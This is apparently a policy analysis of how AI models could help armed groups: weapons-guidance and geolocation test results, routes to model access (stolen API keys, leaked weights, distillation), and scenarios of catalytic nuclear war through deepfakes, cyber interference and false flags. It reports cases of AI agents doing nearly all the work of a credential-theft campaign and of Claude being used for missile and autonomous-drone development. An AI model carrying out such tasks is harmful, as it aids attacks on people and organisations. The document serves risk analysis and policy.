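| Test | Best Claude model | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
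| Locating photographs (median error) | 37 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating users' homes from posts (median error) | 20.1 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Hitting a car moving at road speed | 47% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a fixed target | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a moving target | 77% | Missed most | 53% |
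| Reaching a destination after losing GPS (typical error) | 15–20 m | Over 100 m | Over 100 m |

The gap depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3 was close to the best Claude models at finding people from their posts, and GLM 5.2 did about as well as Sonnet 5. In a separate test, Kimi K3 matched two of the strongest Claude models at sorting people in simulated social media data into categories such as targets and their associates. But Kimi K3 was much worse at steering a drone into a vehicle. Even the best model almost never hit the vehicle when it was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it.

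The intelligence results may matter more for armed groups, because intelligence work depends mainly on labour. One set of simulated accounts contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst around two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes.

The comparison with people is less certain for photographs. The best Claude model had a median error of 37 kilometres in locating them, compared with 151 kilometres for top players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of a street scene. But the players saw different images and could move around in them.

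Anthropic describes the drone results as a lower bound on what the models could do, because they worked alone and a human partner could correct many of their mistakes. This is only partly convincing, because the simulated images were much simpler than real ones. That made the targets easier to recognise in some ways, so a model could do worse outdoors. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells closed models. Independent researchers should repeat the tests.

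These scores cannot be converted into a lag in months, but the length of the lag matters. If an open-weight model matches today's best closed model in a year, safeguards on the closed model can delay a group by at most a year, provided the group can run the open one. Anthropic expects the gap to close eventually.

There is less evidence of armed groups using open-weight models than of them using commercial services. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but Boko Haram's units relied on accounts and subscriptions, so they probably used DeepSeek online. Anthropic's threat report describes a Russian freelance team that was developing a swarm of attack drones and planned to put a small language model on each one. This plan is a clearer sign of the appeal of open weights, because a drone can't reach a company's server when its radio is jammed and has to run the model on board.

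The remaining barriers are hardware and skill. Running the largest open-weight models requires several expensive processors. A group could rent the processors, but the rental company might notice what the group was doing.

### Stolen access and copied models

Access to someone else's AI account is the easiest thing to steal. Companies connect their software to AI services with API keys, which work like passwords and charge the use to the company's account. According to Anthropic, criminals it suspects of links to the hacking collective ShinyHunters stole several such keys while breaking into companies, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives a group the same model as a subscription, but the victim pays the bill and initially looks responsible. The key stops working once the owner or the developer notices.

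These cases also show how far criminals have automated their attacks. One of the suspected affiliates broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group working in a similar way. It now finds criminals and lone individuals doing the same, partly because anyone can download ready-made software for running such agents. It concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. This is plausible, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and such cases do not show how many other criminals tried the same thing and failed.

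A group that stole a closed model's weights could run the model itself, and the developer could not cut off its access. No armed group is publicly known to have done this. It would have to get past a leading company's security, copy very large files unnoticed and find the hardware to run the model. A group could also use weights that someone else had stolen or leaked. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and a copy was circulating online within about a week.

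A third method is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. It does not require breaking into the original developer's systems, but it takes a very large number of answers, as well as the money and engineers to train a model. The only misuse case in Anthropic's report that involved the company's most capable models was one of illicit distillation. An armed group is unlikely to distil a frontier model itself, and is more likely to download a distilled copy that a company has published.

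### Supply by a state

A state sponsor can provide complete weapons with guidance software already installed, and people who know how to use them. The Houthis, whom Iran backs, rely on smuggling for much of their military supply, including ballistic missiles and drone components, according to The National. A chatbot could not replace this support, because it includes tested hardware as well as advice.

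A state sponsor may withhold its best AI systems from a group because it fears that the group will sell or lose them, or that others will blame the sponsor for an attack. Other states can also seize shipments.

AI could weaken the second barrier. A sponsor can send a guidance program as an encrypted file, which a navy can't intercept the way it can a missile at sea. If a group already had rockets and suitable flight computers, better software could make the rockets more accurate without any new shipment.

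State supply also makes the Yemen case harder to interpret. If the cell belonged to the Houthis, its members may have learned about missiles from Iranian trainers or by working on Iranian designs, so a group without a state sponsor might gain much less from using Claude.

### Commercial and captured drones

Consumer drones come with software that keeps them stable, holds their position and follows a route, so buyers get some autonomy without having to develop it. By 2017, when the AI in drones was still fairly basic, Islamic State was celebrating its drone attacks in its newsletter, according to War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*.

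Jihadist groups in West Africa have learned to turn off-the-shelf drones into weapons. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, has mostly used drones to attack soldiers and allied militias in Mali and Burkina Faso, but some attacks have hit civilians, including people at markets, according to BBC reporting in Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that AI was important in helping them learn to weaponise drones.

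AI can also make captured weapons more useful. Armies train their soldiers on new equipment, but a group that seizes an unfamiliar weapon may have no manual and nobody to ask. "Trial and error can kill you", a former Boko Haram commander told Juelich. A model that can identify the weapon and explain a fault can partly replace an instructor.

Small drones carry little explosive and do not fly far, and armies can jam their radio links and satellite navigation. More autonomy would help drones cope with jamming, but Anthropic's tests suggest that AI models can't yet provide it reliably. All the models performed poorly when GPS drifted slowly away from the true position. In gusty wind, the best model landed payloads within 5 metres of a moving target on only 28% of flights, and no other model did so on more than 7%.

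### Insiders and contractors

An employee of an AI company could leak model weights or lift restrictions on an account, and someone at an arms manufacturer could take targeting software. Such insiders are valuable because they bring practical knowledge as well as files, but a group has to find them, win them over and avoid informants, much as it would when recruiting nuclear staff.

Contractors are easier to approach because they already work for different clients. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, a small contractor whose members used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. The team's drone software was meant to choose targets, including people, and to order the detonation without human approval. The team tested the code in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that a drone ever flew with it.

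The team claimed to have funding from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team was not a state entity. An armed group with money could look for similar people, whoever paid for this team's work.

AI may reduce the need for engineers. The Yemen cell gave Claude jobs it might otherwise have given to several of them. This saves money and means fewer people know about the programme. Intelligence agencies often learn about secret weapons work from the people involved, so they may come to depend more on AI companies to notice and report it.

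### The dispute over uplift

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI but doubt that it changes much. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief written with Daniel Byman for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier gradually rather than overnight, and to help the authorities too. HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats* summarises the brief as predicting that AI will strengthen existing trends rather than create new forms of terrorism. Graig Klein of Leiden University similarly calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to lead to brand new weapons.

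In May 2026, before Anthropic reported on the Yemen cell, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in the journal CTC Sentinel, found only limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' capabilities. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke dispute the common picture of extremists as quick and skilful adopters of new technology.

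Broekaert and a different co-author also documented a significant increase in 2025 in terrorist plots that involved commercial AI. The two findings are compatible, because as more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, more plotters will too, including some who would have found the same information with a search engine. A count of plots that involved AI doesn't show how many of the plotters could not have managed without it.

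Anthropic made a similar objection to the GAO tests, pointing out that they had no comparison group working without a model and so could not measure uplift.

GAO acknowledged in its report that the details in the plans were "not novel" and that many were available online, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO still thought the models had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months, and had raised ideas that basic research might have missed. If so, the models would mainly make planning faster. But GAO did not time anyone doing the same work without AI, so the amount of time saved is a guess.

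Anthropic's objection is sound, but it also applies to the company's own weapons tests, which had no comparison group working without a model. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests do not measure uplift directly. The Yemen report and the Boko Haram interviews have the same gap, because nobody knows what either group would have achieved without AI.

Researchers could fill the gap with a comparison like the one suggested for NNSA, but with a harmless task. Teams of hobbyists, some with engineering experience and some without, could write software that lands a small drone on a moving marker. Half the teams could use AI, while the rest would be limited to a search engine and published code. If AI helped only the experienced teams, the sceptics would have a strong case that it mostly benefits groups that are already capable. If it helped the beginners catch up, the pool of dangerous actors would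 be larger than the sceptics think.

The CSIS brief and Juelich disagree less than they seem to. The brief predicts gradual improvement in existing methods, and better explosives and smaller, better-coordinated attacks fit that prediction. Juelich agrees that the known cases fall short of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about, but argues that small gains can add up to new capabilities. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI saves groups time and helps them get more out of weapons they already have. It does not show that AI has given any group a type of weapon it could not otherwise have obtained. The Yemen cell's missiles would have been the best candidate, but they did not work.

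### Which capabilities could reach nuclear forces

Most of these capabilities could not damage a state's ability to retaliate. Heavy concrete and steel protect missiles in silos, and a small drone can't reach a submarine on patrol. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) considers how the first major terrorist attack with AI might happen, and names cyber, biological and chemical attacks but not nuclear ones. This omission is modest evidence that specialists see other dangers as more imminent, although nuclear risks may also get less public attention because so much of the relevant testing is secret.

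Drones are the most direct physical threat because some parts of a nuclear force are in the open. Bombers are parked on airfields, and early-warning radars are large, fixed and easy to find on a map. Ukraine has hit both in Russia with AI-enabled drones. Ukraine had a state's intelligence services and drone industry, but AI models are becoming able to write terminal guidance software, which steers a drone in the last part of its flight. A group that got drones close to an airbase might destroy a few aircraft. This would not disarm a nuclear power, but its government might blame a rival state for the attack.

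Longer-range missiles could have a similar effect. A missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres could reach Israel from northern Yemen. The Houthis have already fired missiles at Israel, though with far more outside help than a chatbot provides. Better guidance would make it easier to aim at a particular site instead of a city. That would matter if the site were part of Israel's nuclear forces, whether or not the attackers knew it.

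Cyber operations have greater reach, but the threat they pose is harder to judge. The criminals in Anthropic's report broke into software suppliers, an airline and an energy company, among other targets. Nothing suggests they reached a nuclear command network, which would be much better protected. But they specialised in getting into organisations through their suppliers, and nuclear command systems also depend on contractors and take in data from conventional networks. A skilled criminal group could break into one of those contractors or networks, but altering a missile warning or blocking a launch order would probably require a state's resources and long preparation.

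AI that helps locate targets is a greater danger to nuclear staff than to hidden weapons. Locating a mobile launcher takes recent satellite or radar data, which a language model can't supply. One user in Anthropic's report, who also developed software for Iranian state systems, had Claude list public websites that exposed US naval movements and gather ships' transponder identifiers. That may help to find a surface ship, but a missile submarine on patrol does not broadcast its position. Its crew may have social media accounts, though. In Anthropic's test, at least one model placed 8% of the Twitter users within a kilometre of their homes, in most cases because they had mentioned a street, a campus or another named place. A group could use such information to threaten or recruit someone with access to nuclear weapons.

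Forged media could affect what a leader believes about an attack, though they can't damage nuclear forces. A group might be able to make a convincing forgery with far fewer resources than it would need for a missile.

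## How a third party could provoke war between nuclear-armed states

A third party that wanted to start a war between two nuclear-armed states would have to make at least one government believe that the other had attacked or was about to. It would not need a nuclear weapon of its own. Strategists first worried about this scenario, called catalytic nuclear war, in the 1950s, but many later decided that such a plan could not work.

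### The Cold War idea

The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. American strategists first feared that a new nuclear power would trick the United States and the Soviet Union into destroying each other. According to Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, they mainly had China in mind. Herman Kahn, a well-known nuclear strategist of the time, argued that the instigator would emerge from the war the least damaged and so gain relative power.

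Donald Kobe set out the theory in 1962. In his version, a third party attacks one of two nuclear powers, the victim blames the other, and the two retaliate against each other.

There were two main reasons to doubt that a small state would provoke a war between the superpowers. It would risk annihilation if either superpower discovered the plot, and no likely gain was worth that. As their arsenals grew, the superpowers became more confident that they could deter a small state from trying. They also improved their early-warning systems and set up direct communications, which made them harder to fool.

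The first objection assumes that the third party has something to lose, but terrorists might not. Governments also began to worry about terrorists in the mid-1970s. According to a 2023 paper on how non-state actors could affect a nuclear crisis, by Anna Péczeli of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US intelligence agencies thought terrorists might become able to detonate a nuclear bomb but probably would not want to, because mass killing would lose them public sympathy. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda made that assumption much less safe in the 1990s.

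Hayes gives three reasons why the idea still matters. Inadvertent nuclear war is possible, terrorism is probably the cause that governments can least control directly, and a terrorist nuclear attack could take many forms, from a credible threat to an actual explosion. He reports that analysts put the chance of nuclear war between states at 0.1% to 1% a year, but says these figures have no objective basis. His three reasons show that a terrorist attack could contribute to a nuclear war, but give little indication of how likely a group is to plan one.

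### Johnson's argument, premise by premise

The fullest case for reviving the idea is by Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. His argument rests on six premises:

1. **A group does not need its own bomb.** Misleading a nuclear-armed state may be easier than stealing or building a weapon. Johnson cites a 2009 study for an international disarmament commission, which warned that terrorists might find it easier to break into a command system.
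2. **Command systems offer more ways in.** They are becoming more digital, more automated and more closely connected to other networks. Governments may also overestimate how secure they are.
3. **The tools are getting cheaper.** AI, cyber tools and drones let a group interfere from a distance.
4. **Leaders judge badly under pressure.** They rely on quick intuition, and they tend to interpret unclear evidence in line with what they already believe.
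5. **There are more nuclear rivalries.** The rivals have different retaliation policies, and some communicate poorly.
6. **Some groups do not fear retaliation.** The main Cold War objection would not apply to them.

The fourth and fifth premises have the most support. Psychologists have studied these biases for decades, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since Kobe wrote.

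The second and third premises are harder to accept for nuclear systems. In his summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Johnson concedes that an attack on early-warning satellites and radars would probably be too difficult for less sophisticated groups, but he expects AI to make it easier. AI has since made ordinary hacking much easier, as the previous section described, but no public case shows a group gaining access to a warning network.

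Johnson raises the sixth premise as a question and does not try to prove it. He deliberately leaves aside the motives of non-state actors, so his article shows at most that a group could start such a war, not that one would try.

Johnson's definition also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Kobe's catalytic war was a nuclear war, but Johnson includes any act by which a third party intentionally intensifies a situation between nuclear rivals. His best real example meets only this looser definition. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

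The article named the wrong Israeli defence minister, so a few minutes of checking would have exposed it. The incident shows that a senior official can react in public to a crude fake, but not that his government would have moved its forces.

The rest of Johnson's case relies on four fictional scenarios involving a false-flag cyberattack, an attack on early warning, a drone swarm and a deepfake. He made the argument again in his 2023 book *AI and the Bomb*. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a very favourable review, draws out the implication that a state or group without nuclear weapons could use AI to exploit the arsenals of those that have them.

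### Péczeli's typology

Péczeli asks more broadly than Johnson how anything a non-state actor does in a crisis could affect escalation. She sorts the outcomes by whether they are good or bad and whether the actor intended them.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Independent researchers use satellite images to show that a feared attack is not being prepared | Companies leave Russia over its war in Ukraine, which weakens its conventional forces |
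| **Negative** | Terrorists set off a nuclear device, or a group spreads false information | The same losses make Russia rely more on its nuclear weapons |

Catalytic war belongs only in the bottom-left cell of the table. The rest of the table shows that private actors can also calm a crisis. For example, if a group forged pictures of missile launchers leaving their base, a researcher could publish a commercial satellite image of the real scene. Both governments could look at the image because it would not be secret.

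The examples in the unintended column are weaker, and Péczeli acknowledges that they are speculative. It's also hard to decide which row an event belongs in before the crisis is over. For example, Ukraine used SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, which was meant for humanitarian purposes, to operate drones against Russian troops. Péczeli counts that as positive if Russia accepts defeat and negative if defeat leads it to use nuclear weapons.

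She also separates direct from indirect action. Direct action means setting off a nuclear device or hacking a command system to launch a missile, and she considers both very difficult. Indirect action means influencing what states do to each other. She thinks this is more likely because the tools are cheap and there are more opportunities to use them. But she does not expect a forgery or a false-flag operation to lead to nuclear escalation in peacetime, because governments would have time to investigate.

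### Forged video, audio and data

Forgery is the cheapest indirect method. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) says that nearly any party to a conflict can now, for the first time, make realistic fake audio and video of its opponent's leaders.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, explains how a deepfake might affect a nuclear decision. When US warning systems detect a threat, officials try to confirm it from both secret and public sources, including foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media. A deepfake could appear in the public sources, or reach the president on his phone before any analyst has seen it. Dumbacher notes that President Trump and his advisers sometimes repost deepfakes. Since a president can legally order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, she fears that deceiving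 him for even a few minutes could be disastrous.

A group is less likely to provoke war with a forgery in the half-hour after a missile warning, because it would not know that a false alarm was under way and would need luck to release the forgery at the right moment. A video that showed missiles in flight would also conflict with satellite and radar data.

A forgery seems more dangerous in a crisis that lasts for days, when it could support a wrong interpretation of a real event. In Dumbacher's examples, an American leader who had seen a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an attack on US allies. Because the test or exercise would be real, satellite data would seem to back up the forgery.

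Known forgeries have so far caused confusion but have not changed the course of a war. In March 2022 a deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and hackers got it onto the television channel Ukraine 24, according to *Face Deepfakes* (2025). Zelensky quickly denied it and Ukrainian forces fought on. But a president who sees a rival threatening war may have nobody he trusts to ask whether the threat is real, unlike a soldier who can ask his commander about a strange order.

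The most relevant case is a 2008 phone call that did not involve AI. That November, while militants from Pakistan were attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, then called the real minister, who said he had made no such call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison. AI voice cloning would make this kind of impersonation easier to attempt and harder to detect.

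A group could also forge data. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a third party floods social media and open mapping sites with false satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The rival cannot tell in time whether they are real, and its generals press for a strike. Johnson admits that the scenario could end differently if software exposed the images or the accused state reassured its rival through diplomats. The rival would probably also have its own satellites, so the scenario is more convincing for Pakistan or North Korea, which have fewer, than for the United States.

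A third party could also provoke war by deceiving the public. In 2017, American military families in South Korea received fake messages ordering them to leave the peninsula. If many had left, North Korea might have concluded that the United States was about to attack. The sender would have needed to deceive only the families, because North Korea would have been reacting to a real evacuation.

Better forgeries also make true statements easier to doubt. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, examines how people reject genuine material because they think it's fake. Viewers might likewise dismiss a leader's televised denial of a forged threat as fake.

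### Cyber interference with warning or communications

A group might instead try to mislead the command system. Johnson suggests that hackers could feed false data into early-warning satellites and radars, or convince a submarine's crew that they were under attack. A submarine at sea has no internet connection, but someone could put malware into its systems during construction or while it's docked for maintenance.

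Making a warning network report a false attack is much harder than breaking into it. The satellite and radar data would have to show the same missiles at the right places and times. A group that compromised only one source would produce the kind of contradiction between sources that ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Péczeli makes a similar point about command systems in general, which have many backups.

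Cutting off communications takes less skill, since the hackers would not have to imitate anything. In peacetime, a government that lost contact with some of its missile units would probably assume a routine equipment failure and repair it. In a crisis, it might suspect that its rival was preparing to attack those units.

Nobody has published a good test of whether governments would blame the wrong state for a third party's attack, but a suitable exercise already exists. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, in which players with nuclear and cyber expertise spend three hours as a national security cabinet responding to a crisis between fictional countries. Researchers could present every cabinet with the same cyberattack on its nuclear command system, but tell only half of them that militant hackers were also active. If most cabinets in both halves blamed the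 rival state and prepared to strike it, Johnson's argument would look much stronger.

### A physical attack on nuclear forces or leaders

The main danger of a drone attack on parked bombers or an early-warning radar would be that the victim might blame a rival state. Losing a radar could look like the first step of a rival's strike, because a rival planning one would have good reason to disable the radar first.

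An attack on a leader could also remove the person most able to stop a war. In May 2023 two drones exploded over the Kremlin. Russia called this an attempt to kill President Putin and accused Ukraine, then a day later claimed that the United States was behind it. Both countries denied involvement, and American officials later told reporters that a Ukrainian unit was probably responsible. Russia's apparently false accusation against the United States did not lead to nuclear war, but Putin was not hurt, and Russian officials may not have believed the accusation themselves.

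Militants have also attacked bases in nuclear-armed states without causing an international crisis. In 2011 the Pakistani Taliban got into a naval airbase in Karachi and destroyed two surveillance aircraft. The group claimed the attack as revenge for the killing of Osama bin Laden, and Pakistan treated it as the work of domestic militants. Terrorists usually want credit for their attacks, which conflicts with any plan to frame a rival state.

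Hayes is mainly concerned with nuclear terrorism. Johnson also discusses it but concentrates on cyber operations against early-warning systems. If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in a city during a crisis, the leader of the country attacked would be under enormous pressure to respond before anyone knew whose bomb it was. Hayes adds that other nuclear-armed states would then react to what they expected that country to do. But the terrorists would first have to obtain a bomb, which remains by far the hardest step.

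### An attack that looks like a rival's

In a false-flag attack, the attacker leaves evidence that points to someone else. Johnson describes a "double-sided" version in cyberspace, in which a group attacks two rival states at once and convinces each that the other is responsible. One state then strikes first because it expects worse to follow, and the other sees the strike as unprovoked aggression.

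The group would have to imitate two governments' hackers well enough to fool both countries' intelligence agencies. In 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware disguised as North Korean. Security researchers found the forgery within about a month, so even a skilled state could not hide its role for long. Many crises, however, end in less than a month.

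Johnson suggests that terrorists might also carry out an attack and falsely claim that the victim's rival had approved it. Lying takes no technical skill, and the claim would be hard to disprove if the rival had armed the group in the past. It would work best where the victim already suspected its rival of sponsoring terrorists, as India has long suspected Pakistan.

Johnson classes catalytic escalation as unintentional because neither of the states that fight had planned it. The third party has, of course, planned it.

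### What the India–Pakistan crises show

Militants have brought India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, into confrontation several times without AI. In all three crises below, India blamed Pakistan for supporting the attackers, and Pakistan denied it.

| | 2001–02 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Militant attack** | Gunmen attacked India's Parliament and killed nine people; five months later, militants killed more than 30 at an army camp | A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir | Gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all tourists, near Pahalgam in Kashmir |
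| **India's response** | Sent hundreds of thousands of troops to the border, but did not attack | Bombed a site near Balakot, inside Pakistan, after 12 days | Struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held territory after 15 days |
| **Pakistan's response** | Sent its own troops to the border | Launched air strikes, shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot | Fought back with aircraft, missiles and drones |
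| **How it ended** | Troops withdrew after about ten months | Pakistan released the pilot within days | Ceasefire after four days |

**Delay and diplomacy helped prevent war in 2001–02.** India's army took about three weeks to reach its positions. By then Pakistan had mobilised too, and foreign governments were pressing both sides to stop. General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's ruler, banned the two groups that India blamed. When the second attack revived the danger of war, American diplomats got him to promise to permanently end militant crossings into Indian-held Kashmir.

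**In 2019, both sides limited their attacks.** India said it had hit a militant camp and no military targets. Pakistan said its strikes had deliberately avoided casualties. Its release of the pilot also removed a reason for India to escalate. The nuclear danger may still have been serious. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that an Indian official told him Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike. By his account, American diplomats spent hours persuading each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. This is one participant's recollection, but if it's accurate, both governments had misjudged each other and the United States corrected them.

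**In 2025, the fighting went much further before it stopped.** On the last day, India struck several Pakistani airbases, including one close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Senior officers agreed the ceasefire over an existing military hotline. Washington said it had mediated, but India insisted the two countries had settled the matter themselves.

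AI played a small part in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. A deepfake of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft spread widely online, and some Indian media repeated the claim. There is no public evidence that it affected either government's decisions.

Johnson uses the 2019 crisis to show how easily a third party might exploit the rivalry between India and Pakistan. The three cases show that a few armed men can start a crisis between nuclear-armed states, but they are weaker evidence for catalytic war as he describes it, because deception did not drive the crises. Pakistan's intelligence services had supported anti-Indian militants for years, so India had some grounds for its suspicion even if nobody in Pakistan's government ordered these attacks. It is also unknown whether the militants wanted a war.

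All three crises ended without nuclear use, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low. If each had carried a 20% chance of nuclear use, the chance of all three ending without it would still have been about half. Restraint has also weakened in one respect, since India struck no sites in 2002, one in 2019 and nine in a single night in 2025.

### The chain of steps

A catalytic war that relied on deception would need five things to happen:

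1. The group has the means to carry out the deception or attack.
2. A crisis between the two states is under way.
3. The target government believes the deception, or takes the attack seriously.
4. The government fails to identify the real culprit and blames its rival.
5. Its leader escalates to nuclear use.

Multiplying the five probabilities together gives the chance of the whole chain happening. That chance is about 1 in 3,100 if each probability is 0.2, an invented figure, and 1 in 32 if each is 0.5.

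The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. This matters because a crisis would raise the last three probabilities. Governments that expect an attack are more likely to believe evidence of one and to blame the obvious enemy, and they have less time to investigate. Their nuclear forces may also be on alert. The table shows the effect of a crisis, again with invented numbers.

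| | Means | Crisis | Believed | Wrong culprit | Nuclear use | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step unlikely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 in 3,125 |
| Crisis raises the last three | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| Same, once the crisis has begun | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 40 |
| A group with the means waits for a crisis | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 8 |
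| Same, with a more cautious leader | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 400 |

In this example, using peacetime figures for every step would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 16. Once a crisis had begun, the risk would be about 78 times the peacetime estimate. A patient group would raise the risk further because it could wait for a crisis before acting, rather than rely on luck for the second step.

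The last row is probably closer to reality than the one above it. A 50% chance that a leader would use nuclear weapons seems far too high, because even after an apparent attack by the rival, the leader could respond with conventional air or missile strikes, as India has twice done, or do nothing.

AI mainly affects the first step, whether a group has the means. If it raised that chance from 0.2 to 0.5, the risk of the whole chain would be two and a half times as high. AI could also make a forgery more believable or help investigators expose it, so it could make the third and fourth steps more or less likely. It has little direct effect on whether a leader chooses to use nuclear weapons.

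The chain also leaves out the route that militants took in South Asia, where they created a crisis by attacking rather than waiting for one. They didn't have to deceive India about who had attacked, because India blamed Pakistan for supporting them. A chain of five unlikely steps can therefore understate the danger where one state already holds another responsible for a group's actions.

### Objections and replies

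**Few groups would want a nuclear war.** Most armed groups fight for territory, power or a population they claim to represent, and a nuclear war could destroy all three. If India and Pakistan fought one, militants in Kashmir would be among the first to suffer. Criminals would lose the economies they steal from. The obvious exceptions are the rare sects that welcome the end of the world.

The usual reply is that a group may want a crisis without wanting a nuclear war. After the attack on India's Parliament, Pakistan moved troops from its Afghan border to face India while al-Qaeda fighters were fleeing across that border. This helped al-Qaeda, whether or not anyone planned it. A group seeking such a distraction might start a far larger conflict than it intended. That would be a miscalculation that began with a non-state actor, not a catalytic nuclear war. The objection is therefore a good argument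 against the risk of catalytic nuclear war in the strict sense, but a much weaker one against the broader danger that militants will start a crisis.

**States investigate before they retaliate.** India waited about two weeks in both 2019 and 2025, long enough to examine a video or question a suspect. In *Pyrite or Panic* (2025), Wilde recommends dealing with deepfakes by relying more on better institutions and less on digital tools. A government can check where a recording came from and whether evidence from its own agents and satellites supports it, instead of judging it by how real it looks. Alarm about deepfakes has also been exaggerated before. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) collects warnings, dating to at least 2018, about a threat to the election that mostly did not materialise.

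But an investigation helps only if leaders act on it. In July 1914 an Austrian official, Friedrich von Wiesner, investigated the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and reported that he had found no evidence that Serbia's government had directed it. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia 15 days later. Investigators would also have far less time if a group interfered with a warning system, perhaps only minutes if the state had adopted launch on warning.

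**Rivals can talk to each other directly.** Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and the Indian and Pakistani armies used theirs to end the fighting in 2025. A leader who sees a forged threat can call and ask whether it's real, much as Rice did in 2008.

Hotlines do not cover every rivalry equally well. Dumbacher says the United States has one with Russia but not with China. The American and Chinese defence ministries do have a telephone link, but in February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Callers also have to prove who they are, as the Mumbai hoax showed.

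A rival's denial proves little. Hotlines between leaders are most useful against a forgery, such as a faked threat, because the accused leader can point to evidence that the threat was never made. They are much less useful after a real attack by a group with suspected links to the accused state. India struck Pakistan after the 2019 and 2025 attacks in Kashmir, although Pakistan denied any role in them.

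## Which measures address which risk

A hotline might stop a leader from acting on a forged threat, but it would not stop a smuggler from obtaining uranium. The table shows which of the four pathways each main measure addresses, and whether the risks it deals with begin with a state, a non-state actor or both.

| Measure | Pathway | Who takes the first step | Who has adopted it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
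| Pledges of human control | Accident | State | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states | A person who acts on bad information |
| Fail-safe reviews, risk assessments, fault trees | Accident | Both | The United States has ordered reviews; civil regulators use fault trees | Wrong judgements about a rival |
| Agreements not to attack nuclear sites | Miscalculation | State | India and Pakistan | Command posts and undeclared sites |
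| No first use, or giving up launch on warning | Deliberate use, accident, miscalculation | State | China and India declare no first use | A leader who breaks the promise |
| International inspections | Proliferation | State | Nearly all states without nuclear weapons | Hidden plants |
| Resolution 1540 and physical security | Proliferation | Non-state | All UN members are bound by the resolution | Uneven enforcement |
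| Account bans and threat sharing | Miscalculation, proliferation | Mostly non-state | Leading AI developers | Open-weight models |
| Weight protection and limits on open release | Miscalculation, proliferation | Both | Some developers | Models that are already public |
| Crisis channels | Miscalculation, accident | Both | Several pairs of rivals | Real attacks, and calls that nobody answers |

### What states have promised about human control

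Human control means that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists pledges by seven nuclear-armed states. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | The decision, the information behind it and the launch |
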